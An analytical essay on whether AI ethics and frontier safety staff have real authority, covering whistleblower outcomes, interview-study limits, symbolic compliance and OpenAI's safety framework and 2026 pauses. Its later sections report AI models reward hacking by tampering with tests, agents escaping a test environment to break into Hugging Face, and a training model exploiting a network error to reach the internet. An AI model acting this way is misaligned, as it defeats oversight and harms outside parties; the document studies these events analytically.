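|---|---|---|
| Harm to career | 43–57% | 13–17 |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% | 7–12 |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% | 5–9 |
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% | 17–20 |
| Harassment | 27–37% | 8–11 |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% | 6–9 |

Beri and Baker give ranges because the sources left some outcomes unclear. The lower figure counts only the cases they were sure of, and the upper figure adds the unclear ones. The ranges do not account for the small sample. With only 30 cases, the true share of notable whistleblowers whose careers suffered could be anywhere from about a quarter to about three-quarters.

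The cases also come from lists of famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. The lists may overrepresent retaliation because it makes a better news story, and they leave out cases that ended quietly, like that of the crane engineer whose employer welcomed his report. On the other hand, fame can help a whistleblower's career recover. Erin Brockovich, who took on the energy company Pacific Gas and Electric, received $2.5 million from the settlement and became a well-known campaigner. Someone whose report led nowhere may have lost as much as the people in the sample without gaining any public sympathy.

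Half the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually went to outsiders. This fits the idea that people escalate when their employer ignores them, though cases that employers resolved internally are unlikely to become famous. Whistleblowing can also damage a person's health. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, 13 of whom reported stress-related problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

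These figures describe people who reported wrongdoing such as fraud and safety violations, often to regulators or the press. They don't measure the risk for an analyst who tells a product manager about an accent gap, because her objection is part of her job and usually stays inside the company.

An employee who raises concerns about a lawful product may have less legal protection than one who reports a violation. Beri and Baker recommend banning retaliation against AI whistleblowers and creating an office to take their reports, let them remain anonymous and advise people who are unsure whether a violation has occurred. But the office would deal with breaches of AI regulations, and a product can treat some users badly without breaching any. In the policy brief *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) call for stronger whistleblower protections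 from governments and companies. A company's policy could cover concerns about lawful products, although the company would then be enforcing it against its own managers.

### Is this ordinary workplace conflict?

A sceptic could say that what ethics staff describe happens in every office. Security engineers and accessibility specialists also lose arguments over launches, and most people who miss a promotion can think of an unfair reason. Some proposals from ethics staff are presumably bad, and a manager may be right to reject one and later give its author a mediocre review.

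Ali and colleagues cannot rule this out from their interviews, because they had no personnel records to check the accounts against. No one they quote describes losing a job or a promotion over a particular concern. The man in trust and safety left before the situation he feared had arisen. The hostility the doctoral student described came partly from a norm that, by her account, applied to engineers in general. The interviews are good evidence of fear and stress, but much weaker evidence of retaliation.

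The reaction seems to depend on what the concern is about. In Widder and colleagues' study, an employer welcomed the report of a crane bug, while a manager threatened to fire an engineer who objected to a flood-insurance rule. This suggests that the conflicts have more to do with the cost of fixing the problem than with personality or poor manners, though two cases prove little.

Ethics staff have conflicts with colleagues more often than other employees do, because their job is to find problems in other people's products. If each objection had a 3 per cent chance of seriously damaging a relationship that matters for someone's career, an engineer who raised one concern a year would run a 3 per cent risk that year. An ethics worker who raised ten would run a 26 per cent risk (1 − 0.97¹⁰), assuming the chances are independent. Each dispute might still look ordinary to the manager involved.

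Colleagues may dread internal auditors too, so the harm to ethics staff may come less from ethics as a subject than from having to criticise products without the power to stop them. A company could test this by identifying everyone who reported a serious security or ethical flaw in the past five years and comparing the two groups' pay, promotions and departures over the two years after their reports. If security staff had the right to stop a launch and ethics staff did not, and only the ethics staff fell behind, lack of authority would be a likely explanation.

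## Whether the findings still hold

Most researchers in this field have relied on interviews, and a study that followed ethics and safety staff for several years would be unusual. It is unclear how much interviews can establish, and whether companies have changed since this research began in 2019.

For their review, Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, ran keyword searches in computer science and general academic databases, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies of people working on AI in industry. Of the resulting 161 papers, 107 date from 2023 or later, compared with two from 2019.

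| Method | Number of papers | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry (watching people at work while questioning them) | 3 | Not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not given |

The review by Deng and colleagues has some errors. They report that the interview studies ranged from 12 to 55 people, but give a standard deviation of 25.79 for study size, which is impossible with that range. They also put the share of papers with participants from the United States at about 80 per cent in one place and 38 per cent in another.

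All nine reviewers have published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they may be a little generous about the methods. The five who work at Microsoft Research may also be generous about the progress of large companies. One of the five, Hanna Wallach, co-wrote the paper that introduced Fairlearn, Microsoft's fairness toolkit, and the reviewers count the spread of such toolkits as an improvement.

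### What interviews can establish

Interviews are useful for showing that something happens, and how. If an ethics worker credibly describes a launch that went ahead over her objection, that one interview shows that this can happen. She can also explain why she did not appeal to a vice-president, a reason no launch record would contain.

Interviews are much worse at showing how often something happens. The 106 interview studies average 27 participants each, or nearly 2,900 in total. But if most researchers recruited people through their own contacts and referrals, as the core studies did, the samples are all likely to be skewed in the same way, and adding more interviews doesn't correct this.

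Interviews are also weak evidence of causes. Ethics staff mostly blame launch dates and revenue for their difficulties, and they may be right. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) point out in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that researchers have concentrated on commercial technology companies, where commercial pressure is an easy explanation. They interviewed 14 people who build, study or oversee AI systems for fighting human trafficking, in settings that included law enforcement, research and support for survivors. The interviewees broadly shared a moral purpose, but disagreed about what responsible work required and narrowed, postponed or dropped some ethical concerns.

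Part of the difficulty was that ethical questions came up as technical ones. Some features that developers use as signs of trafficking in escort advertisements also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Choosing which features to count can affect whom the police investigate, even though it looks like a data problem. An ethics worker with a veto over launches might never hear about such a choice.

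The study suggests that interviews in technology companies probably overstate how much of the problem comes from the profit motive, and that some of it would remain in an organisation with no revenue target. The study does not exclude the effect of commercial pressure, though, because some of the 14 worked in commercial organisations and the others presumably had budgets and deadlines too.

### Who agrees to talk

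Non-disclosure agreements and company lawyers kept many people from talking to Ali and colleagues. People who have been through a serious dispute probably have more to fear from breaking an agreement than people who enjoyed their jobs, so their silence makes conditions look better than they are. Some contented employees are silenced too, because lawyers worried about trade secrets will stop them from describing unreleased products.

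Frustrated people may be the most willing to talk, which would make conditions look worse than they are. The researchers added to this effect by telling participants that they wanted to learn about barriers and challenges. Someone whose advice was usually taken might have thought she had little to contribute.

These two effects could be large. Suppose researchers contact 150 ethics staff, 60 of whom have faced serious obstruction, and 25 people agree to an interview.

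| Who is readier to talk | Obstructed staff who agree | Other staff who agree | Share of interviewees who were obstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated people | 15 of 60 | 10 of 90 | 60% |
| People with nothing to hide from a lawyer | 5 of 60 | 20 of 90 | 20% |

The true share is 40 per cent in both cases. Ali and colleagues could not know how the people who declined would have answered, so nobody can tell from their data which case is closer to the truth.

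The shortage of managers' accounts probably makes managers look less reasonable than they are. A product manager might, for example, have rejected an ethics worker's fix because security staff had found something worse the same week. But managers do not seem to dispute the main finding. Harrison, Ajjan and colleagues, in *Bridging the gap*, interviewed managers and executives and found that companies had put ethical principles for AI into practice less widely than one might expect. Deng and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey by Jacques Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, whose companies struggled to turn published guidelines into daily practice. Executives have little reason to invent this problem. They are less likely to admit punishing someone for raising a concern, so their accounts do little to settle whether the work harms staff personally.

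Only nine of the 161 papers include participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues report that in several studies of Asian practitioners, many technically trained people were enthusiastic about new technology and played down responsible AI. Di Di (2023) found that American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners saw it as a way to narrow income gaps between regions. The literature therefore probably overstates how aware AI workers worldwide are of these issues.

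It is hard to guess how well findings about the authority of ethics staff in California apply elsewhere. One study in the review describes how Germany's tradition of works councils, which give employees a formal voice in their companies, helped make ethical frameworks part of company life. Ethics staff in countries with such institutions may have more power than those in California, while staff in other countries may have less.

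Some interview studies are more positive. Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*, studied five digital technology businesses in the UK and reported company values that support an ethical culture. The sample is small, and companies with a good ethical culture may be more willing to let researchers in. Even so, the study is a useful reminder that researchers who set out to study barriers will mostly find them.

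### What has changed since 2019

Deng and colleagues make a substantial case that awareness of responsible AI has improved. By awareness they mean recognising that responsible AI exists and matters to one's organisation, even without the skills to practise it. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In more recent studies, even people outside responsible-AI teams could explain why responsible AI mattered.

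Laws seem to have helped. Europeans often said they first learned of these ideas through the EU's data protection law, while Americans and Britons more often cited company policies and public debate. Companies have also created specialised jobs, such as responsible-AI engineers, designers and policy analysts, and some have set up steering committees or made their checklists compulsory.

| Task | Studies up to about 2022 | Studies since 2023 |
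|---|---|---|
| Fairness testing | Often missing; developers found bias by chance or after outsiders complained | Some companies have set procedures and specialist staff |
| Explaining a model's results | Staff improvised their own methods | Some companies have formal requirements, and staff adapt standard tools to their audience |
| Documentation | Absent or patchy | Designated staff keep records, including databases of faults that users report |
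| Involving users | Staff saw the need but seldom acted on it | Users help with testing, mostly after the main features are finished |
| Managing data labellers | Teams left the work to outside firms with little oversight | Some teams have revised pay and provided mental health support |

Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, so an apparent change in practice may only reflect a change in who was interviewed. Suppose one in five data scientists tested models for fairness in both 2020 and 2024. A researcher who interviewed 20 data scientists in 2020 would have found about four who did. By 2024, companies had created jobs for fairness specialists, so she could have interviewed 20 of them through LinkedIn, and perhaps 18 would have described regular testing. The share would appear to rise from 20 to 90 per cent, although data scientists in general were no more likely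 to test.

Something like this may have happened in the review. Deng and colleagues cite seven papers for the claim that many practitioners now have established fairness testing. One of them, *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), covers people who specialise in fairness. Another, judging by its title, is about people who try to break language models "in the wild". Seven is also a small share of the 107 papers published since 2023, though many of the others were not about fairness testing. Specialists would have been hard to find in 2019, so their existence is a real change, but it does not show that ordinary product teams test more than they did.

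Surveys have a similar problem. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Marie Oldfield in which a larger share of respondents considered fairness important than in a 2019 survey by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues. Oldfield acknowledged that the two surveys differed in design and in the people they reached.

Interviewing the same people twice avoids this problem. Vaast (2025), in *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, used 55 interviews from 2020 and 43 from 2023 to study how AI developers cope when there are good arguments for opposite courses of action. Deng and colleagues report that the second round went back to the same 26 practitioners, presumably those who took part in both rounds. They also report that these practitioners, whether or not they had worked in responsible AI for years, thought people in general had begun to treat AI ethics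 as an important issue.

This is the best evidence of change in the review, but it has limits. If the 55 interviews in 2020 were with 55 different people, more than half of them did not return, and some may have left the field in frustration. Spending an hour discussing ethics in 2020 may also have made participants notice the subject more afterwards. The change they reported was in how much people cared about AI ethics, and people can care about a fault without having the power to fix it.

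The review also covers a slightly earlier period than its date suggests. Academic papers often appear a year or two after the interviews they report, as Vaast's did. Papers published up to August 2025 therefore mostly describe conditions in 2024 or before, and are unlikely to cover a company that disbanded its ethics team in 2025.

### What has not changed

Deng and colleagues found that many people, even practitioners responsible for responsible AI, often still lack the expertise or training to do the work. More than 120 of the papers reported this, about as many as reported that companies give the work low priority. In a 2022 study, practitioners tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column that recorded sex. This seldom works, because a model can often infer sex from other information, such as job history. Some practitioners also trusted charts about their models without fully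 understanding them, and used the charts to explain away suspicious results. Researchers observed this reliance on charts in 2020 and again in studies from 2023 to 2025.

Generative AI has made the shortage of knowledge worse. User researchers and policy staff told interviewers that these systems were harder to understand than older models that sort things into categories. A company that had trained its staff to test a loan model would have to train them again to test a chatbot.

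In over 100 papers, researchers or practitioners complained that guidelines and tools were too general to use. The tools concentrate on a finished model's output and offer little help with earlier decisions, such as what problem to solve or which data to collect, although ethics staff say those are the decisions they can change most easily.

Staffing has improved somewhat since 2024, but practitioners still reported large gaps between responsible-AI teams and the teams building the models. Start-ups had even more trouble finding support than large companies did. Some companies have considered algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve medical research on people. Such boards remain fairly rare and often lack clear authority or resources.

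*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports a survey on awareness of AI ethics, which 414 people in 43 countries answered in August and September 2024. The researchers recruited 276 through Prolific and 138 through online forums and social media. Nearly half were developers, software architects or data scientists, and 76 were managers or executives. Only five were AI ethicists or legal staff, so the results are mostly about the people ethics staff have to persuade.

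Managers and requirements analysts, who work out what a system has to do, were more likely than others to build ethics guidelines into development, and they often led risk assessments. Security and privacy staff mainly relied on traditional measures such as encryption. People in government and mid-sized companies described firmer ethical rules than people in smaller or less structured workplaces. But familiarity with ethical principles varied more within job types than between them, so two developers might differ more than a typical developer and a typical manager. If this is right, an ethics worker cannot predict from a colleague's job title how much explanation the colleague will need.

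Baldwin and colleagues found that familiarity with government initiatives, especially the EU AI Act, was the best predictor of familiarity with ethical principles. This fits the evidence that laws raise awareness. However, respondents rated their own familiarity with both, so the correlation may partly reflect some people's tendency to rate themselves highly.

The sample also likely makes the industry look better than it is. Prolific respondents had to use AI tools at least weekly, and some of the others came from the researchers' own LinkedIn and X followers, who may be unusually interested in ethics. Only 16 respondents were in Asia. The researchers removed 24 people whose answers looked AI-generated, based on their length and wording, but they may have missed some AI-generated answers or removed people who wrote their own.

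A single survey cannot show a trend, and this one's main questions were about knowledge and habits rather than the power to delay a launch. Its results are compatible with Deng and colleagues' account of wider awareness, but that awareness is patchy. The newest interviews with engineers, from 2026, fit the same pattern. The engineers could name the ethical problems in their products but felt unable to act on them.

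### Roles that may be symbolic

The growth in specialised jobs is perhaps the clearest improvement since 2019, but it is also the easiest for a company to fake. Deng and colleagues call this danger symbolic compliance, which means adopting the offices, documents and reviews that regulators expect without changing what the company does.

Their main precedent is the personnel offices that Lauren Edelman studied, which American employers set up when anti-discrimination law was vague about what it required. Suppose a woman sues because her employer keeps promoting less qualified men. The employer shows the judge its equal-opportunity office, training records and complaints procedure. If the judge accepts these as proof of a serious effort, the employer may win without explaining the promotions. Other employers then have a reason to set up the same kind of office. Ari Waldman later observed a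 similar pattern in how companies handle privacy.

A company could do the same with AI. If a patient complained that the appointment system could not understand him, the company could produce an impact assessment, a model card and the name of its head of responsible AI. None of these would show whether anyone had fixed the fault. Under Bromley and Powell's theory of decoupling, the company's practice would match its policy but still not produce the intended result.

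Symbolic roles make the improvements in the review look larger than they are. Deng and colleagues think that symbolic compliance may already be emerging in responsible AI. Many organisations are creating roles, committees and review procedures, which become symbolic if they do not affect product decisions. According to Baldwin and colleagues' summary, a 2025 survey of responsible-AI programmes by Anka Reuel and colleagues found that companies can look better prepared in their structures and procedures than they are in practice.

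Ali and colleagues also suggested that ethics staff may lack authority and resources because companies intended the role to be symbolic. But their interviewees looked for allies and argued for changes, and some of them succeeded. Even if a company creates an ethics office for show, its staff may take the work seriously, and a later scandal or law could give them more power than anyone planned.

Researchers could tell the difference by recording, for every concern that a company's ethics staff raised in a year, whether the product team changed the product, delayed it or launched it as planned. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators require companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. If regulators ask only for documents, companies will presumably supply them without necessarily addressing the risks.

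### Foundation-model developers

Most of the studies in the review concern older kinds of machine learning, such as models that predict whether a borrower will repay. Far fewer cover generative AI, and fewer still cover the companies that train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on.

Foundation models divide responsibility between companies in a new way. A company that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model may hold the patient data needed to test it for bias but know little about how the developer trained the model, and the developer may never see the patients' conversations. Ethics staff at either company could have full authority over their own product and still be unable to find the cause of a fault.

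Deng and colleagues also expect work at foundation-model developers to be different. They say researchers should study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because the fast pace and high stakes there may produce distinct forms of accountability and distinct difficulties. They write that it "remains unclear" whether findings about documentation, accountability, expertise and organisational dynamics also apply to foundation-model development.

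## Authority and measurement in frontier safety teams

Researchers have hardly studied working conditions in the safety teams of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the evidence comes from company documents and press reports, so the best way to judge whether the findings about ethics staff also apply to safety staff is to compare the two groups' positions in their companies.

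### What safety teams do

Ethics staff usually examine one product at a time, while safety staff at a frontier developer work on the model itself, which the company may build into many products. Companies divide the work differently, and one person may do both jobs.

| Work | Question the staff try to answer | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the model do what its developers and users intend? | Training methods, tests for deception and cheating |
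| Safeguards | What stops a user, or the model itself, from doing something dangerous? | Refusals, monitoring, limits on who gets access |
| Evaluation | What can the model do if someone pushes it hard? | Test scores, reports from expert testers |
| Preparedness | Which abilities would be dangerous, and is the company ready for them? | Scenarios of harm, danger thresholds, reports to leaders |

Much alignment work concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software scores the attempts. A model can learn to raise its score by cheating, such as by tampering with the test. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026, which recommend checking training data both by hand and with AI agents, and adjusting the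 scoring to deduct points for cheating.

Evaluators want to know the worst a model could do. To find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI's evaluators test it on five stages of the process, from the first idea to the release of the agent. They use a version that rarely refuses, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals.

Preparedness staff decide in advance which model abilities would be dangerous. OpenAI set up a team to do this in October 2023. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), the team would report on each model's risks, and leaders would use the reports to decide whether the model was ready for release.

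### The argument for carrying the findings over

The argument that safety staff work under the same conditions as ethics staff goes like this:

1. Ethics staff lack authority and usable metrics because they advise on other people's projects in a company that depends on regular releases.
2. Safety staff also advise on other people's projects in a company that depends on regular releases.
3. So safety staff also lack authority and usable metrics.

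This argument does not depend on the subject of the work. If it is sound, a chemist who tests whether a model helps with nerve agents should face the same launch deadlines as the analyst who tests how well the appointment system handles accents.

The claim that ethics staff lack authority and metrics is plausible, though it rests largely on their own accounts. It is more doubtful for safety staff, who have written rules, technical skills that the company needs and tests that produce numbers. Most ethics staff could not count on any of these. Metrics do not guarantee authority, however, since a safety team could have excellent numbers and still lose every argument about a launch.

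### Who decides under a safety framework

A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and on who decides. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, sorted models into four risk levels. The company could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored "high" or lower. Leaders made the decisions, and the board could veto them.

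The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in hacking if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

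Few ethics staff can point to a rule this specific. OpenAI divides the job of applying it among its leadership, a board committee and an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which scenarios of severe harm to plan for | The advisory group approves them |
| Whether the framework covers a doubtful case | The advisory group |
| Whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, and whether those safeguards are sufficient | The advisory group assesses this and makes a recommendation |
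| Whether to accept the recommendation | OpenAI's leadership |
| Whether to delay a major release until the company resolves a safety concern | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

The board committee can delay a release, according to OpenAI's update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). The Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of the company's approach as of May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026).

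The advisory group controls several technical questions that affect the outcome. For example, it can ask for more tests, which takes time. Leaders must consult it about the release itself but can reject its advice. The board committee can place a hold, but its members are directors, so a safety worker who wants one has to persuade them or hope they notice the problem themselves.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may not represent safety staff. The *Preparedness Framework* describes it as a cross-functional group of company leaders, whereas *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the same version, describes a team of "internal safety leaders". If its members include people responsible for launches, some of the bargaining between safety and product happens before the group makes a recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation,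 and can report suspected violations of the policy. A safety worker can therefore find out that leaders overruled the group, which many ethics staff could not have done at their companies.

OpenAI also asks the advisory group to keep its proposals as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The company may lower its own safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change and that its safeguards stay stricter than the rival's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. It says the company "may" take these decisions to the advisory group, which makes consulting the group sound optional,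 although this is a public summary and the internal procedure may be stricter.

Other companies' frameworks are often less clear about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34. One criterion was whether the company had a senior executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on it, three companies scored 25 and the rest scored zero. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who could make the final decision or veto it.

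These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company that consulted its safety staff about everything would still score badly if it published little, and one with an excellent document would score well even if nobody followed it. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for a young industry.

The frameworks have some legal force in California, where SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Lawyers could overrule executives in disputes about ethics, so a safety worker who can show that a launch would violate the framework may get the legal department's support. But it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a framework that only commits the company to considering a pause is hard to violate.

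On paper, OpenAI's safety staff are better placed than most ethics staff, because the company has to test its models before release and has written down what should happen if a test goes badly, but they cannot refuse a launch themselves.

### Expertise and usefulness

Product teams can usually finish their work without ethics staff, but frontier developers are less able to do without alignment staff because alignment often makes a model more useful. For example, OpenAI's framework includes among its safeguards "instruction alignment", a model's ability to understand and follow even vague instructions, which customers also want. Alignment researchers also did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's preferences between its answers. This method became a standard step in making chatbots.

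An alignment researcher can often truthfully say that her proposal will improve the product. Ahlawat and colleagues found that this was one of the few arguments that reliably persuaded product teams.

Safeguards staff have a harder time showing the benefits of their work. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million questions about biology in a week, 100 of which are attempts to make a weapon. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of the dangerous questions and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones would stop 99 dangerous questions, along with about 50,000 from students, doctors and vaccine researchers. The product manager can count the resulting complaints and cancelled subscriptions, but the safeguards team cannot show that any of the 99 questions would have led to an attack.

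Safety staff also have powerful colleagues who share their concerns. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark helped write a September 2026 paper warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. Probably few ethics teams have had a chief scientist who writes papers on their subject. This support gives safety staff influence, perhaps a lot of it, but they still lack authority if their leaders can overrule them.

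### Computing power

Ethics staff had to ask product managers for data and engineers' time. At a frontier developer, the scarce resource is often compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run models. To test a new alignment method, a team might have to train the same model with and without it, then compare the two. The company could instead use those chips to train its next model or serve paying customers.

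In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, which was to research how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on social media that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that this had made its research harder. The team evidently still had to compete for compute despite the public promise, though Leike's account does not establish how much it received, and OpenAI's leaders may have seen the matter differently.

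There have been signs of change since then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was giving more compute to studying how its systems reason and act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that monitors what models do during training and testing, which adds an estimated 20 per cent to the compute those activities use.

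The 20 per cent that OpenAI spends on monitoring suggests that it takes the risk seriously, but is weak evidence that researchers like Leike would now get the chips they ask for. Monitoring is part of running its models, and OpenAI has decided that it cannot responsibly run them without it. It could, however, postpone a long-term alignment experiment for a year without any immediate consequence.

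Competition for compute may also be getting worse. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers conducted in 2025. Ten of them described a trade-off between using chips for internal research and using them to serve customers. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If leaders believe that, a safety team's request for chips will look very expensive, and the finance department can calculate the cost. The same ratio could help safety teams if AI systems became good at alignment research, but someone would still have to decide to spend the chips on it.

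### Measuring abilities and preventing catastrophes

Engineers often got no answer when they asked ethics staff how accurate a model had to be. Safety staff set thresholds before testing, but the scores still need interpreting.

Suppose a company gives a new model 20 hacking tasks and has decided beforehand that eight successes would point to the High level. The model completes seven. With so few tasks, the standard error of its success rate is

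√(0.35 × 0.65/20) = 0.107,

or about 11 percentage points, so its true rate could easily be above the 40 per cent line. An evaluator who gave the model better tools might also get it to complete nine. OpenAI accepts this problem. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and calls its thresholds "indicative". The advisory group can ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts, but the framework leaves the final determination to "holistic judgment".

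One sign that a model has reached the Critical level in AI research is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. The company could measure this precisely, but only after months of the acceleration it wanted to prepare for. OpenAI therefore also looks for an earlier sign, an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists, though this is much harder to measure.

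Companies also disagree about what to measure, or at least cannot easily compare results. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants industry-wide limits on capability to rest mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Pachocki conceded that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code. A model that predicts text well may or may not be good at hacking.

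All these numbers measure what a model can do. Showing that a safeguard has prevented a catastrophe is much harder. OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The team that wanted to slow sharing on a social platform had too few assaults to count, and a frontier safety team hopes to have no catastrophes at all.

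If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of three years without one is (1 − *p*)³, which falls below 5 per cent only when *p* is above 63 per cent. By the usual standard, a company that has used a safeguard for three years without a catastrophe can therefore rule out only a yearly risk above 63 per cent. Even 30 years without one would not rule out a yearly risk of 9 per cent. By contrast, the analyst testing the appointment system could estimate the failure rate for patients with strong accents to within about two percentage points from one week's 1,500 calls.

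Safety staff can test a safeguard by counting how many attacks on it succeed. If testers attack it 1,000 times and never succeed, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 0.3 per cent. But real attackers may try other kinds of attack, and a test may not resemble ordinary use. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the tests companies publish before a release "maybe have not been representative" of how they had used the models.

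The intern at the social media company had to show that the platform caused harm before anyone would slow it down. Under OpenAI's framework, once a model crosses one of the thresholds, nobody has to prove that a catastrophe would follow. Leaders are supposed to keep the model back until its safeguards are good enough. This only helps safety staff if the people who judge the safeguards can reject them without being penalized.

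### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its most capable models several times in 2026.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Stopped some uses of its models in research, such as running code |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level in hacking | Slowed Astra's development and stopped work that did not meet stricter security rules |
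| 18 August | It announced further safeguards | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 20 September | A model in training got limited access to the internet | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days |
| By November | It needed more time to meet its safety standards for GPT-6.1 Astra | Held the model back |

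In the July case, OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test, so the danger came from an evaluation. Its evaluators need to see what a model can do when it rarely refuses, but testing this way is hazardous without other controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August measures to two developments, the break-in and the concerns about Astra.

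The Astra case is good evidence that a written rule can matter. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of internal tests and experts' assessments, then published it the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra was below the Critical level, rather than waiting for proof that the model had reached it.

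The rule also had gaps. When OpenAI published the framework in 2025, it expected to update the text before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting it in mid-August 2026. The 2025 text called for a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards of a Critical standard, but the company stopped only some Astra work and continued the rest under new requirements. It could fairly argue that the new requirements were the missing safeguards, or that the rule did not strictly apply to a model that might have reached the Critical level, and OpenAI itself decided both questions.

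The September pause followed a similar pattern. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training had exploited a network configuration error. In November OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back to allow more time to meet the company's safety standards.

These decisions show that OpenAI's leaders were willing to accept delays, which the company described as a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom. They do not show that safety staff could have forced the delays. Whether staff could have done so depends on what each side wanted.

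| Safety staff wanted | Leaders wanted | What happened | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | A pause | A pause | Nothing about safety staff's authority |
| A pause | To go ahead | The work went ahead | Safety staff had no authority over it |
| A pause | To go ahead | A pause | Safety staff had authority, or persuaded the leaders |

After a break-in at another company, the leaders had reasons of their own to stop, including lawsuits, angry regulators and the risk of a second attack. A pause that would have happened anyway tells outsiders very little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI's safety staff can compel a pause. After an incident like July's, OpenAI would pause 95 per cent of the time if they had that power and 90 per cent of the time if they did not. Seeing the pause should then raise the estimate to

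(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 31 per cent.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, because the company cites its own safety standards rather than a particular incident. If the corresponding figures were 80 and 50 per cent, the estimate would rise to 41 per cent. But the July and September incidents had given leaders good reason to be cautious, and OpenAI itself judges whether a model meets its standards.

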